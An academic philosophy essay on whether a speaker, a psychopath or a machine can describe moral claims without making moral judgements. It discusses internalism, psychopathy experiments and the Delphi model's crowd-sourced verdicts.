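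Bromwich borrows an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge to avoid relying on any special claim about morality. A man she calls Albert can pick out sofas as well as anyone, but he has come to believe that sofas are works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse if anybody sat on them. He treats the sofas he has seen people sitting on as exceptions. Bromwich concludes that Albert can identify sofas without understanding what a sofa is. So correct use is not always enough for understanding, and an internalist can say this without assuming internalism.

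However, Albert's remarks about sofas reveal his misunderstanding, whereas Patrick says nothing odd about morality. Bromwich acknowledges this difference, but replies that she needs Albert only to show that someone can use a word correctly without understanding it. She does not claim that amoralists have strange theories. Her reply is fair, but it leaves us with no positive reason to think that Patrick fails to understand.

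The colour case includes a positive reason. If the blind woman gained her sight, she would learn what red looks like, which is plausibly something about red that she did not know. It is unclear whether Patrick would learn anything about what "duty" means if he began to care about refugees. He might say "Now I see what people were talking about", as some converts do, but he might equally say that he had always known it was his duty and had not cared. In *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, Jaffro (2015) argues on other grounds that responding to value is unlike responding to colour. His target is Smith's account of moral reasons, but if he is right, we should hesitate to apply conclusions about colour words to moral words.

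Smith's comparison has a further problem. Even if the blind woman has not fully mastered "red", she seems to believe that the tomato is red, and if it is green she is mistaken about it. Albert also has beliefs about sofas, since otherwise his theory could not be a mistaken theory of sofas. People often make judgements with concepts they only partly understand, so an incomplete grasp of "duty" would not show that Patrick has failed to judge.

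Svavarsdóttir thinks internalists carry the burden of proof. As Wallace (2001) presents her argument, Patrick's behaviour needs explaining, and a theory that rules out a promising explanation in advance has to justify doing so. Internalists rule out the explanation that he makes the moral judgement but does not care. They can justify this only by appeal to internalism, which is circular. Wallace agrees with her, while Bromwich thinks externalists also have to defend an assumption about what understanding is.

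Appeals to common sense have not resolved this. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) reports that when Shaun Nichols asked ordinary people about psychopaths, most said that psychopaths could understand moral requirements without being motivated to follow them. That favours the externalists, though a questionnaire may not distinguish understanding a requirement from judging by it. Björklund and colleagues also mention that philosophers may have different concepts of moral judgement. If so, a philosopher who says Patrick makes moral judgements and one who denies it could both be right.

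### Weaker links between judgement and motive

Cases like Patrick's have led many internalists to weaken their view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who spends twenty years helping the sick and poor, decides she has done enough, and no longer feels moved to help, although she still thinks she ought to. She seems neither depressed nor insincere. On one weaker view, deferred internalism, her thought still counts as a moral judgement because her earlier judgements of the same kind moved her. The case would be more doubtful for someone who had never been moved by such thoughts.

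On other versions, the motivation can be someone else's. Jon Tresan holds that a belief counts as a moral belief only if beliefs with that content motivate people in the believer's community. Björklund and colleagues explain this with Tresan's comparison to planets. A planet necessarily orbits a star, but nothing in its own make-up forces it to, and the same rock drifting through space would not count as a planet. Similarly, Patrick's belief may not motivate him at all and still count as a moral judgement because his neighbours act on beliefs like it.

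Wallace proposes that moral judgement requires no motivation. Patrick might accept that he has a duty to help and that this gives him a reason to help, yet feel no inclination to, perhaps because he is depressed. He would then be irrational. If he instead accepts the duty but denies that duties give him any reason to act, he is not irrational and has still made a moral judgement, though he is mistaken about reasons if Wallace is right that duties provide them.

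The amoralist therefore supports line 2 only on certain views. On Brink's view, Patrick can judge, so he isn't an example of someone who can describe moral claims but not judge them. On Smith's view, Patrick applies moral words without judging, which comes close to supporting line 2. But Smith also denies that Patrick has mastered those words, and someone who hasn't mastered "wrong" may not be able to describe moral claims fully either.

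### Asking whether an aim is good

Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, recommends a game in which you ask a thoughtful acquaintance, in the middle of a moral conversation, what she means by her moral words. She may reply indignantly that you know perfectly well what she means. If she takes the question seriously, she may mention happiness, love or honesty. You can then ask whether happiness is always good, and she will probably find that a sensible question.

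G. E. Moore based an argument on such questions in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" simply meant "pleasant", then "It is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as pointless as "It is pleasant, but is it pleasant?" Yet people who know both words can ask the first question and disagree about the answer. Moore thought the same would be true of any proposed definition, and concluded that goodness is not identical with any natural property, such as pleasantness.

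Moore's critics answer that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People who knew what "water" meant could once ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property. This reply weakens Moore's conclusion about what goodness is, but not his observation that competent speakers can still ask whether something with a given natural property is good.

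In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks bases an account of judgement on that observation. A person who makes moral judgements can step back from anything she wants or intends and ask, "yes, but would it be good?", and her answer affects what she does. Sparks calls this reflective distance. Someone who treated every moral question as a question about maximising utility, and could not wonder whether maximising utility was right, would not be making moral judgements in his sense, even if utilitarianism were true.

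This requirement may be too demanding. Jeremy Bentham thought that "right" and "wrong" had meaning only when interpreted by the principle of utility, and he condemned English prisons and much else on that basis. It would be strange to say that he never judged them wrong. Sparks could reply that he requires only the ability to ask whether utility is good, which Bentham surely had, whatever he said about definitions. Young children are a harder case for Sparks. A four-year-old who protests that it is unfair to give her brother the bigger slice seems to judge, but she may not be able to question her own aims.

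Sparks uses the account to explain why some ways of building artificial intelligence would not produce moral judgement. One is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. If the designers fix what earns the reward, Sparks thinks, the program cannot question the goal of collecting it. Training a program to predict people's moral verdicts does not help either, because the program would not be examining its own motives and might preserve the errors of a particular time and place.

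The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out uncertain about what people prefer and learn by observing them. Sparks thinks this more promising, but points out that people have preferred terrible things, including the subordination of others because of their race or sex. A machine that was certain what everyone preferred should still be able to ask whether satisfying those preferences would be right. He does not think such a machine is impossible to build, though he admits that nobody knows what kind of uncertainty it would need or what would end its reflection.

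His argument about fixed rewards seems too hasty to me. Natural selection shaped human beings by how many descendants they left, yet people can still ask whether having children is good. Whether a particular program can likewise question what it was rewarded for depends on how it works after training, and the reward its designers chose does not settle that.

### Could anyone describe without judging at all?

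A serious objection to Line 2 is that nobody could fully master a moral concept without making judgements with it. Someone who would not infer "It is raining" from "It is raining and it is cold" does not understand "and", however often he uses it. Perhaps someone who would never call anything wrong, whatever he learned about it, does not understand "wrong" either. But he needs to understand "wrong" to describe moral claims, because a speaker who says "Most people think it was wrong" without grasping the thought that it was wrong does not know what he is attributing to them.

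New cases make the objection stronger. McDowell argued that an outsider could not learn to apply a community's moral words to new cases just by noticing what the old cases shared, because they might share nothing except their connection to what the community cares about. To know whether a group would call a practical joke cruel, an outsider has to see why cruelty matters to the group. McDowell thought the outsider must understand this concern but need not share it. Someone who can see an act as its critics see it may already be close to judging it.

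One good reply is that a historian can master "witch" and "blasphemous" without believing that anyone was a witch or that anything was blasphemous. Another is that the comparison with "and" suggests at most that anyone who understands "wrong" must accept some sentences containing the word. These could be sentences like "If it was wrong, she ought not to have done it", which a person can accept without condemning anyone. Mackie thought that moral judgements involve an error, and nobody supposes that he didn't understand them. But he had presumably made many of them before he reached that conclusion, and he defended moral views of his own in the later parts of *Ethics* (1977).

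I think the objection is probably right about full mastery but wrong about most description. A clerk can report what a code forbids, and a pollster can report what people condemn, with a much weaker grasp of "wrong" than McDowell has in mind. If "describing" includes this sort of work, line 2 is plausible. If it means explaining moral claims as well as a person who lives by them could, line 2 may be false. But it also becomes much harder to establish that a given speaker can describe, because a doubt about whether he can judge is then also a doubt about whether he fully understands what he is describing.

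Cognitivists object that a system that believes people think the nurse did wrong already has beliefs, and if it understands what it is attributing to people, it already grasps the thought that she did wrong. To judge, it only needs to believe that thought. Cognitivism does not imply that this takes an additional faculty. The title of Williamson's *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021) suggests a similar attitude. Williamson says there that objections to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true, have long struck him as much weaker than people suppose.

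Dropping the words "people think" from a sentence is easy but produces only a verdict, while dropping them from a belief changes what would make the belief true. Suppose a man learns that the pollster miscounted and that most people approve of what the nurse did. If he then says that she did nothing wrong, he may have been reporting opinion all along, or he may have relied on the majority as a guide to what is wrong, which is a form of moral deference. To find out which, one can ask him whether the majority could be mistaken. If he finds the question senseless, he uses "wrong" to mean only "condemned by most people". If he can wonder about it, he can at least think of an act as wrong and not merely condemned, which a moral belief requires, and he can go on to believe that it is wrong.

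On a cognitivist view, then, the gap between describing and judging is small for a system that really has beliefs. The objection does not show that the gap is small for a system without them. It also gives expressivists and internalists no reason to change their minds, since they think a belief without the prefix still lacks the attitude or motive that a judgement requires.

### What behaviour could show

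Behaviour is imperfect evidence for any of these accounts. Patrick's inaction does not prove that he has no motive, since an internalist may say that his motive is too weak ever to show. Even when someone does the right thing, the motive may not be moral. Björklund and colleagues discuss Andrew Sneddon's cases of people who act as they judge they should, but only for non-moral reasons, as a shopkeeper might give honest change to protect his trade. A machine might similarly act in line with its verdicts only because its designers had rewarded it for doing so.

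| What judging requires | What a machine would need | Could behaviour show it? |
|---|---|---|
| A belief with moral content (cognitivists; Brink asks for no motive as well) | Beliefs about acts themselves, beyond beliefs about what people think of them | In part. Its verdicts should change with the facts about the act, and it should allow that the majority may be mistaken. Someone who doubts that machines have beliefs would want other evidence. |
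| An attitude or an accepted norm (Blackburn, Gibbard) | A settled attitude that guides what it does and that it defends in discussion | In part, over a long period and when keeping to the norm is costly. A good imitation could pass a short test. |
| Motivation, unless the judge is irrational (Smith) | Some tendency to act on its own verdicts | In part. Acting on a verdict when nothing else favours it would count as evidence, but a failure to act might be irrationality. |
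| Motivation in the judge's community (Tresan) | Membership of a community in which beliefs with the same content motivate | Mainly the community's behaviour, once we know what the machine believes. Whether a machine can be a member is a further question. |
| Reflective distance (Sparks) | The ability to question any aim, including those its designers gave it, and to act on the answer | In part. Asking the question in words is easy, so it would also have to change what it does when the answer is no. |

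## People who know the moral rules but may not judge by them

Patrick, who argues well about duties to refugees but never helps any, is imaginary, but researchers have looked for real people like him in two groups. The first is psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative and feel little guilt or empathy, but often know which acts other people condemn. The second is patients who behaved well until an injury or tumour damaged the front of the brain. Someone in either group may say "It was wrong" of an act that does not trouble him at all, and it is hard to tell whether he is judging the act or only reporting that other people consider it wrong.

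Researchers mostly measure psychopathy with a checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare (not the philosopher R. M. Hare). A trained assessor interviews the person, reads his records and scores him out of 40. The items fall into four "facets": affective (callousness and lack of remorse), interpersonal (lying and manipulation), lifestyle (impulsiveness and irresponsibility) and antisocial (delinquency).

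### If the teacher allowed it

The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his associates devised the moral/conventional task for children. An examiner tells the child short stories about misbehaviour, in some of which somebody suffers and in others of which somebody only breaks a school rule or a custom. Dolan and Fullam (2010), in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, set out a typical version. In its four moral stories, a child hits another, knocks another over, smashes the school piano or takes someone's bag. In the four conventional ones, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out without permission, and a child turns his back on the teacher. After each story the examiner asks:

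1. Is it OK to do this?
2. How bad was it, on a scale from 1 to 10?
3. Why is it bad?
4. If the teacher said that anybody could do it, would it be OK?

A child can answer the first question by reciting the school rules, which forbid both hitting and talking in class. The fourth question removes the rule. A child who had only learned a list of rules should now say that both acts are fine, while one who objects to hitting itself should still object. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) reports that children as young as three accept talking in class if the teacher allows it, but not hitting or pulling hair. Royzman and his colleagues (2011) explain that, in the theory behind the task, people see the wrongness of stealing or hurting someone as largely independent of existing rules. They still condemn such acts when they imagine that an authority has allowed them, or that they take place in a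 culture that approves of them.

No rulebook says that people go on calling hitting wrong whatever the teacher says, but a speaker might know it anyway. He could then answer the fourth question correctly, as a well-informed anthropologist could, without objecting to hitting at all. So the task can distinguish judging from reciting the school rules, but not from describing how people use the word "wrong".

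### Offenders who condemned everything

James Blair (1995) gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in secure hospitals in England. He expected the psychopaths to treat hitting as a mere breach of the rules, which a teacher could permit. Instead, they tended to say that talking in class, like hitting, would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. They were also less likely than the other patients to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was bad.

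Blair suggested that the psychopaths did not see the difference between the two kinds of act, and condemned both because they hoped to be released and wanted to seem reformed. Levy points out that their answers also fit the hypothesis that psychopaths regard every rule as a moral one. Other people answer this way too. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin gave people a test of cognitive reflection, which measures the tendency to check a tempting first answer. They report that people who did badly were more likely than those who did well to say that harmless acts, such as wearing pyjamas to work, are wrong whatever the prevailing norms. A psychopath who condemns talking in class may therefore have a general habit of answering quickly and severely.

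Dolan and Fullam put Blair's eight stories to 115 boys, with an average age of 16, in secure care or young offenders' institutions in north-west England. The researchers kept the answers confidential from custodial staff. The 45 boys with the highest psychopathy scores judged both kinds of act more leniently than the 39 with the lowest, whereas Blair's adult patients had judged severely. We would expect this difference if Blair's patients had been trying to please and these boys saw no point in it. But the boys were also much younger, and may not have believed the promise of confidentiality.

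On the ordinary questions, the boys with high scores distinguished moral from conventional acts as well as the others did. When the questions involved the teacher's permission, they distinguished them less sharply than the 31 boys with middling scores. This is some evidence of a weakness when reciting rules no longer helps, although it did not appear in the comparison with the low scorers, where one would expect the biggest difference.

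The task may also fail to identify moral judgement in anybody. Levy notes that boxers can waive their right not to be punched, so permission sometimes makes a harmful act acceptable. Pinching someone hurts a victim but is less serious than blocking the entrance to a motorway at rush hour by parking across it. Someone who thinks acts are wrong because God forbids them makes wrongness depend on an authority, yet surely makes moral judgements. Blair's task also asked adult men, some of them violent, about a school piano.

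### Telling offenders how many acts are wrong

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners sixteen scenarios and told them that half described acts that would be wrong even without any rule against them. They disclosed the proportion so that prisoners who wanted to look reformed could not simply put all sixteen acts in that group. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately the prisoners sorted the acts, and the researchers concluded that the evidence did not show that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

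Levy objects that the 2012 study asked a different question from Blair's. Blair had asked his patients whether an act was wrong regardless of the rules. As Levy reads it, the study asked prisoners whether normal people would think so, which tests knowledge of how people use moral language. An anthropologist can do well on such a test whatever her own moral beliefs.

Taken literally, the instruction that Levy reports, that eight of these acts would be wrong without any rule, is a moral claim and not a claim about people's opinions. But the prisoner also learns from it that there is an answer key, which somebody else has filled in. If he thinks that all sixteen acts would be wrong, or that none would, he cannot say so. He has to pick eight, and the sensible way to do that is to guess which eight the researchers have in mind. Only a prisoner who already agrees with the key can give his own view,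 and he will get the same score as one who guesses the key correctly.

Knowing the number also helps people who are unsure. A prisoner who can spot the eight trivial breaches of custom gets the other eight right by elimination, without considering whether violence is wrong. Levy similarly says that the format gave psychopaths a "cognitive scaffold". He adds that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in the answers, as one might expect if prisoners were working out a pattern in other people's usage.

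This does not prove that the prisoners were guessing. Someone who thinks violence is wrong does not need to work out what the researchers think, and intelligence helps people with most tests, including tests of what they believe. In later work, the same researchers described the forced choice as a purer test of moral understanding "in a socially objective sense". If that means knowing which acts society treats as morally wrong, the test is good, but a prisoner can have this knowledge without making any moral judgements.

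One result seems to point the other way. Although the total score did not matter, prisoners with higher scores on the affective facet did worse. Levy argues that when cleverness is not enough, people have to rely on their own judgement, and those who lack empathy then judge badly. But people without much empathy may also be worse at predicting what others will condemn. If that explains why these prisoners did worse, their failure was one of description.

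A better remedy is to ask about people's own standards and society's separately. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some participants what they themselves found acceptable and others what society would. If people with psychopathic traits know society's standards but hold different ones, their answers should differ from other people's only when they give their personal view. This was roughly true of their general preference for doing nothing over acting. But in how far they took account of moral norms, people high in psychopathy differed both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. In how they weighed consequences, most of the difference came from their understanding of society's standards. So a person with these traits may also be wrong about what society finds acceptable.

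### "Would you do it?"

Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) used moral dilemmas instead of school stories. They tested 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, along with 35 healthy men. Each man read 21 dilemmas in which harming somebody would bring some benefit, usually to others. Seven involved "impersonal" harm, done at a distance, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. The other fourteen involved "personal" harm, such as pushing a man in front of the trolley to stop it.

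All three groups accepted impersonal harm more often than personal harm, and their judgements did not differ significantly (*F* = 0.21, *p* = 0.81). Yet in a separate stress test, only the psychopaths had no significant rise in cortisol, a stress hormone. Cima and colleagues concluded that judging such cases does not require normal emotional processing, and that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care.

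With only fourteen psychopaths, the study cannot rule out a moderate difference between them and the comparison groups. On eight of the eleven dilemmas in which the harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths gave more permissive answers on average, and on four of these the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. The answers varied so much within each group that these gaps could have arisen by chance.

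The wording of the question matters even more than the numbers. The men answered yes or no to "Would you…?" followed by the act, which asks a man to predict what he would do. He might say no because he thinks the act is wrong, because he fears prison, or because he does not want to touch a stranger. He might also say yes and still think it is wrong, just as some people eat meat and think that is wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* compares what people would choose with what they find acceptable. As its title indicates, psychopathic traits went with a difference in choice but not in judgment. If that is right, "Would you…?" is a poor substitute for "Is it wrong?", especially with psychopaths.

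Cima's team also worried that the psychopaths might be lying, so they asked all the men how important it was to keep a promise to a friend or not to steal. The groups again gave similar answers. But everyone knows the approved answers to such questions, so a man who wanted to please the examiner could easily have given them. A more recent Dutch study compared 24 psychopathic patients with 28 other people and also found no overall difference. PsyPost's *Researchers observe a surprising moral tendency among impulsive psychopaths* describes the study's question as one about moral permissibility, but the wording was again "Would you…?"

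*Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions* reports a study that did ask people how wrong an act was. The researchers scanned the brains of one group while they rated how guilty they would feel about everyday misdeeds, and then scanned a second group of 32 who rated how wrong the misdeeds were. The second group rated harming others as much more wrong than harming oneself, and their ratings had no significant connection with their psychopathic traits. This is better evidence that people with psychopathic traits make ordinary moral judgements, though a participant could still have produced the ratings by thinking of what most people would say.

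### Patients with frontal damage

Psychopaths may never have cared about morality, but Adina Roskies (2003) discussed people who apparently once did. They had suffered damage in adulthood to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the lower middle of the front of the brain. Neurologists sometimes call the resulting condition "acquired sociopathy", because previously responsible patients may begin to neglect their families and make disastrous decisions while remaining as intelligent as before.

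The best-known of these patients, whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot, did well when researchers asked him to resolve moral dilemmas and explain his reasons. He could list ways of handling an awkward social situation and predict the result of each, but at the end of one session he said he still would not know what to do. Patients like him also lacked the slight increase in sweating, measured as skin conductance, that most people have when they see disturbing pictures.

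Roskies argued that these patients still make sincere moral judgements. They learned moral words in the normal way, and they continue to use them correctly and reason with them. She took the missing skin response, together with their behaviour, as evidence that the judgements no longer motivate them. If both claims are true, the simplest form of motivational internalism is false.

Critics have questioned both. Sweating at a picture differs from being motivated to keep a promise, and a patient might have a motive but plan too poorly to act on it. Elliot's tests of judgement were about imaginary people in imaginary situations. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine have argued that internalists are instead interested in a person's judgement about what he himself ought to do now. Someone who explains well what a stranger should do may be doing what an ethics lecturer does when she works out what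 Kant would say.

There is also evidence that the verdicts change a little. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave patients with this damage the same kind of dilemmas that Cima's team later used. The patients answered normally in most cases, but were more willing than other people to harm one person directly to save several. So the injury may have affected their moral judgement as well as their motivation.

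Even if Roskies is right about her patients, they do not refute the weaker views that most internalists hold today. Smith can say that brain damage has made the patients practically irrational. A deferred internalist can say that their present thoughts count as moral judgements because similar thoughts motivated them before the injury. The deferred internalist cannot say this about a psychopath whom no moral thought has ever motivated, so psychopaths are the more important test.

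### What ordinary people say about psychopaths

Shaun Nichols (2002) surveyed people about John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has no emotional reaction to hurting others. John has killed people for money, and says he knows that hurting others is wrong but does not care whether he does wrong. Most respondents said that John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong. This result seemed to favour externalists, and Nichols took it as a problem for internalism as a claim about what our moral concepts mean.

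Nichols also described a mathematician called Bill, who has no such emotions either but never hurts anyone, because he considers it irrational. Most respondents denied that Bill really understands that hurting others is morally wrong. This is puzzling, since Bill behaves far better than John. Respondents may have taken John at his word, because he says he knows hurting people is wrong, whereas Bill talks only about rationality. In that case, their answers were about what John had said rather than what a judgement requires.

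Gunnar Björnsson and colleagues (2015), in *Motivational Internalism and Folk Intuitions*, tried to repeat Nichols's study and got quite different results. In further surveys, they asked separately whether an unmotivated person understands that an act is wrong and whether he believes it. People were more willing to say that he understands it than that he believes it, and the researchers think that a majority have some internalist conception of moral belief. However, an earlier survey by Caj Strandberg and Fredrik Björklund (2013) found surprisingly little support for the best-known versions of internalism.

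The difference between "understands" and "believes" matters more here than the percentages. "John understands that hurting people is wrong" may mean that he grasps what the claim means, or that he knows it is true, which would require him to believe it. Nichols's respondents could have agreed with the sentence in the first sense and still thought that John makes no moral judgement. Even if they all meant the second, the survey would be evidence of how people use the word "judgement", not of what goes on in a psychopath's mind.

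### Three readings

On one reading, psychopaths make no moral judgements, at least about harm, and only know how others use moral words. Levy defends a version of this. He argues that knowing an act is wrong requires believing that it is, and that a psychopath may track other people's use of "wrong" without sharing their beliefs. Internalists usually argue from a psychopath's lack of motivation, but Levy does not need internalism because he denies the belief directly. He limits the claim to acts that are wrong because they cause distress. By his account of the evidence, psychopaths score lower than other people on questions about harm and fairness but normally, or nearly so, on questions about authority, loyalty and purity. They would then make moral judgements about loyalty but only be able to describe other people's judgements about cruelty.

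Cima and colleagues think instead that psychopaths judge as other people do but lack the motivation to act on those judgements. The normal ratings of wrongness support this view, but most of the evidence for it comes from questions that a person could answer by predicting his own behaviour or repeating what others think.

A third possibility is that psychopaths do judge, but badly. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas miss the problem because people can solve them by applying abstract principles. In its sample from the general public, people with more psychopathic traits gave different judgements when asked specifically about causing fear. This would explain why the results depend so much on the kind of question. It would also fit the finding that young offenders could tell hitting from talking in class, but did so less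 sharply once the teacher had given permission.

The third reading seems to fit the published results best, though it may not be true of every psychopath. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, the four facets of psychopathy were related in contrasting ways to people's decisions in dilemmas, so two men with the same total score may answer very differently. Their average could look normal even if neither man was. It is also possible that one man judges without caring while another does not judge at all.

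Levy's version makes a prediction that could help to separate them. He expects psychopaths to deny that some moral rules are binding on them if they are asked the right questions and have nothing to gain by pleasing the examiner. An offender who trusts that nobody with power over his release will see his answers might say, "People call it wrong to frighten someone, but I can't see that it is." He would then be describing a moral claim but declining to make it. If he said, "It is wrong, and I don't care", and maintained this when the majority disagreed with him, he would be much closer to the amoralist whom externalists describe. Smith would still deny that he had succeeded in making a moral judgement, and another questionnaire would not settle that.

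## Verdicts learned from other people's verdicts

An offender who says "It is wrong" may only be repeating what he has heard other people call wrong, but nobody can review his childhood to find out. Researchers know much more about how a computer program learned. Delphi, a program that the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) put online in October 2021, learned to give moral verdicts from verdicts that people had given. A visitor could type "helping a friend" and get "It's good", or type "helping a friend spread fake news" and get "It's bad". Its developers and their critics soon disagreed about whether such answers describe people's opinions or prescribe what is right.

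### How Delphi was built

Delphi's technology is out of date, but the same dispute arises over any program that learns the way it did. Its developers, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, described it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million pairs of situations and verdicts. About 1.5 million of these come from an earlier set of rules of thumb, such as "It is kind to protect the feelings of others". The rest come from everyday scenarios, short stories about good and bad conduct, and offensive social media posts. The verdicts were supplied by annotators, mostly educated white Americans doing small paid tasks online.

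Some entries contain verdicts that no person gave. The developers needed statements for Delphi to reject, so they automatically reversed many of the rules. For example, the collection pairs "It is rude to protect the feelings of others" with the answer "No, it is kind".

They started from a language model that could already answer common-sense questions, because moral verdicts often depend on ordinary facts. Someone who knows nothing about electricity cannot see what is wrong with asking a child to touch a socket with a coin.

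Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, express the training in symbols. Let *s* be a situation and *j* a verdict. The model gives each possible verdict on a situation a probability, *p*(*j*|*s*), and training adjusts the model to make

−∑ log *p*(*jₙ*|*sₙ*)

as small as possible, where the sum runs over all the pairs in the collection. (The critics presume that the developers used this standard formula or a similar one.) The total grows whenever the model gives a low probability to the verdict in the collection.

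Suppose 100 annotators consider the same situation, and 70 call it rude while 30 call it okay. If the model gives "rude" the probability *q* and "okay" the probability 1 − *q*, this situation adds

−70 log *q* − 30 log(1 − *q*)

to the total, which is smallest when *q* is 0.7. So the model does best by matching the way the annotators divided. Whether the act really is rude appears nowhere in the formula. Talat and colleagues conclude that even a good *p*(*j*|*s*) could at best give the result of polling the same people at the same time.

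### What the accuracy figures measure

Delphi's answers agreed with the crowdworkers' 92.8 per cent of the time on situations that the developers had kept out of the training data. The figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose language models, were 60.2 and 79.5 per cent. Jiang and colleagues take this to show that language models need explicit moral teaching.

That conclusion is doubtful, because GPT-3's score rose to 82.8 per cent once its instructions included at most thirty sample questions and answers. That is too few to teach it much about right and wrong, so the samples more likely showed it what kind of answer the researchers wanted. GPT-4 was tested without samples, so its score may be too low for the same reason.

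For the comparison with GPT-3, three crowdworkers judged whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible, and the majority decided. But a crowdworker can find "It's rude" a plausible answer and still disagree with it, so the test measures whether Delphi gives the sort of verdict that people expect. It would measure whether the verdicts are right only if people's expectations about such matters were right.

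### Descriptive or normative?

Downes (2021), in *Ask Delphi*, quotes the website, which describes Delphi as "a computational model for descriptive ethics". On this account, when Delphi says "It's bad", this is short for something like "People would say it's bad".

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, replied that Delphi was really an inconsistent model of normative ethics. In 2022 they said the same of every model that gives moral verdicts on whatever people type in. They call such models inconsistent because annotators disagree. A survey can record that some people approve of white lies and others condemn them, but a moral code that both approved of and condemned them would contradict itself.

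Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral judgement prescribes how things ought to be.
2. Delphi produces moral judgements.
3. So Delphi prescribes how things ought to be, whatever its makers intended.

Suppose that moral judgements prescribe what to do, though not every philosopher agrees that they do. Delphi produces verdicts, but so does an actress playing a hospital matron, and she prescribes nothing when she speaks her lines. To reach their conclusion, Talat and colleagues would have to show that Delphi's verdicts do more than the actress's lines. Elsewhere in the paper they argue nearly the opposite, that language models mimic without understanding and have no intention to communicate.

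The argument is better when it is about the publisher of the model. A "No entry" sign has no intentions either, but the council uses it to tell drivers what to do. Perhaps AI2 likewise told people what was right by publishing a program that outputs "It's wrong", even if AI2 meant only to report opinion. Talat and colleagues also say that such a model cannot avoid "creating and reinforcing norms". That claim is about the model's effect on people, so it does not require the model to mean anything.

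### One model, two labels

Two websites could run identical copies of Delphi. If a visitor to each typed in "reading a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity", both copies would compute the same probabilities and select the same verdict, but one website could display "Most annotators would say it's wrong" and the other "It's wrong".

The two computers do the same thing until they display the answer. If the model is normative, it is normative on both websites. But then a program that predicts how voters will answer a question about abortion is normative too, which is hard to believe. If only the website that displays "It's wrong" is normative, the difference is the label, which the people who run the website chose.

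The label also affects whether the answer is true. Talat and colleagues mention that majorities in parts of Europe hold hostile views about Roma people. If the annotators came from such a place, "Most annotators would say it's wrong to let a flat to a Roma family" could be true, while "It's wrong to let a flat to a Roma family" would be false. A user who doubts the claim about annotators can ask to see the data, but one who rejects the bare verdict needs to argue about discrimination and has nobody to argue with. The annotators never saw her question, and the developers can say that the opinions are not theirs. Talat and colleagues think this is dangerous because societies revise their moral views through open disagreement, as they did over slavery.

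A critic could reply that visitors ignore labels, so both websites would have the same effect. AI2's descriptions of Delphi varied. In its December newsletter, AI2 (2021) called it "capable of suggesting moral judgments about any situation", whereas *Featured Demos* lists it as a prototype "designed to model people's moral judgments". The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, in the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, recall that AI2 first billed Delphi as a "moral machine". AI2 added a disclaimer within days, then required visitors to accept conditions before asking anything. Allen and Karlan feared that ordinary users might still credit Delphi with moral authority. Some people did describe Delphi as a judge. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* tells readers they can type in any action "and Delphi will judge it".

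We can't tell from this history how much labels matter, because the developers changed the model and the disclaimers at about the same time. A better experiment would randomly assign people to one of the two imaginary websites and later ask for their own view of the act. If both groups had moved equally far towards Delphi's verdict, the words "most annotators would say" would be a poor safeguard. But the experiment would only measure the effect on visitors. Delphi's output could still be a description of what annotators would say, just as a bestseller list is still a record of what people bought even if shoppers treat it as advice.

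### When a prediction counts as a mistake

Delphi's developers have become more careful in their claims. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, a preprint first posted in 2021 and later revised, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues wrote that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time". The 2025 article gives the same percentage as the rate at which Delphi's predictions "match the judgement labels annotated by crowdworkers". It presents Delphi as a system for predicting the moral judgements of US participants, not for prescribing a "moral truth". The developers also say that they release the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its verdicts.

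Jiang and colleagues do not always treat Delphi as a predictor of annotators' opinions when they discuss its failures. One test combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 statements such as "Poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answer contradicted the declaration in 1.3 per cent of cases, most often for poor people and people from regions in conflict. The developers assume that everyone has all these rights and count any disagreement as evidence of bias. But a system that predicts annotators' opinions has made a mistake only if the annotators would have answered differently. If the annotators share the prejudice, calling Delphi's answer a failure is a moral judgement by the developers, though a reasonable one.

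When the developers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the rate of disagreement fell to 0.2 per cent. They suggest that the original wording is about the world as it is and the new wording is about an ideal world. If so, some of the supposed errors may have been descriptions, just as a person who denies that the homeless have a certain right may be complaining about the law.

It can also be unclear whose opinion Delphi should predict. Delphi classified eating with the left hand in India as normal. Jiang and colleagues call this incorrect because people there consider the practice unclean and offensive, but it may have been an accurate prediction of what Americans would say.

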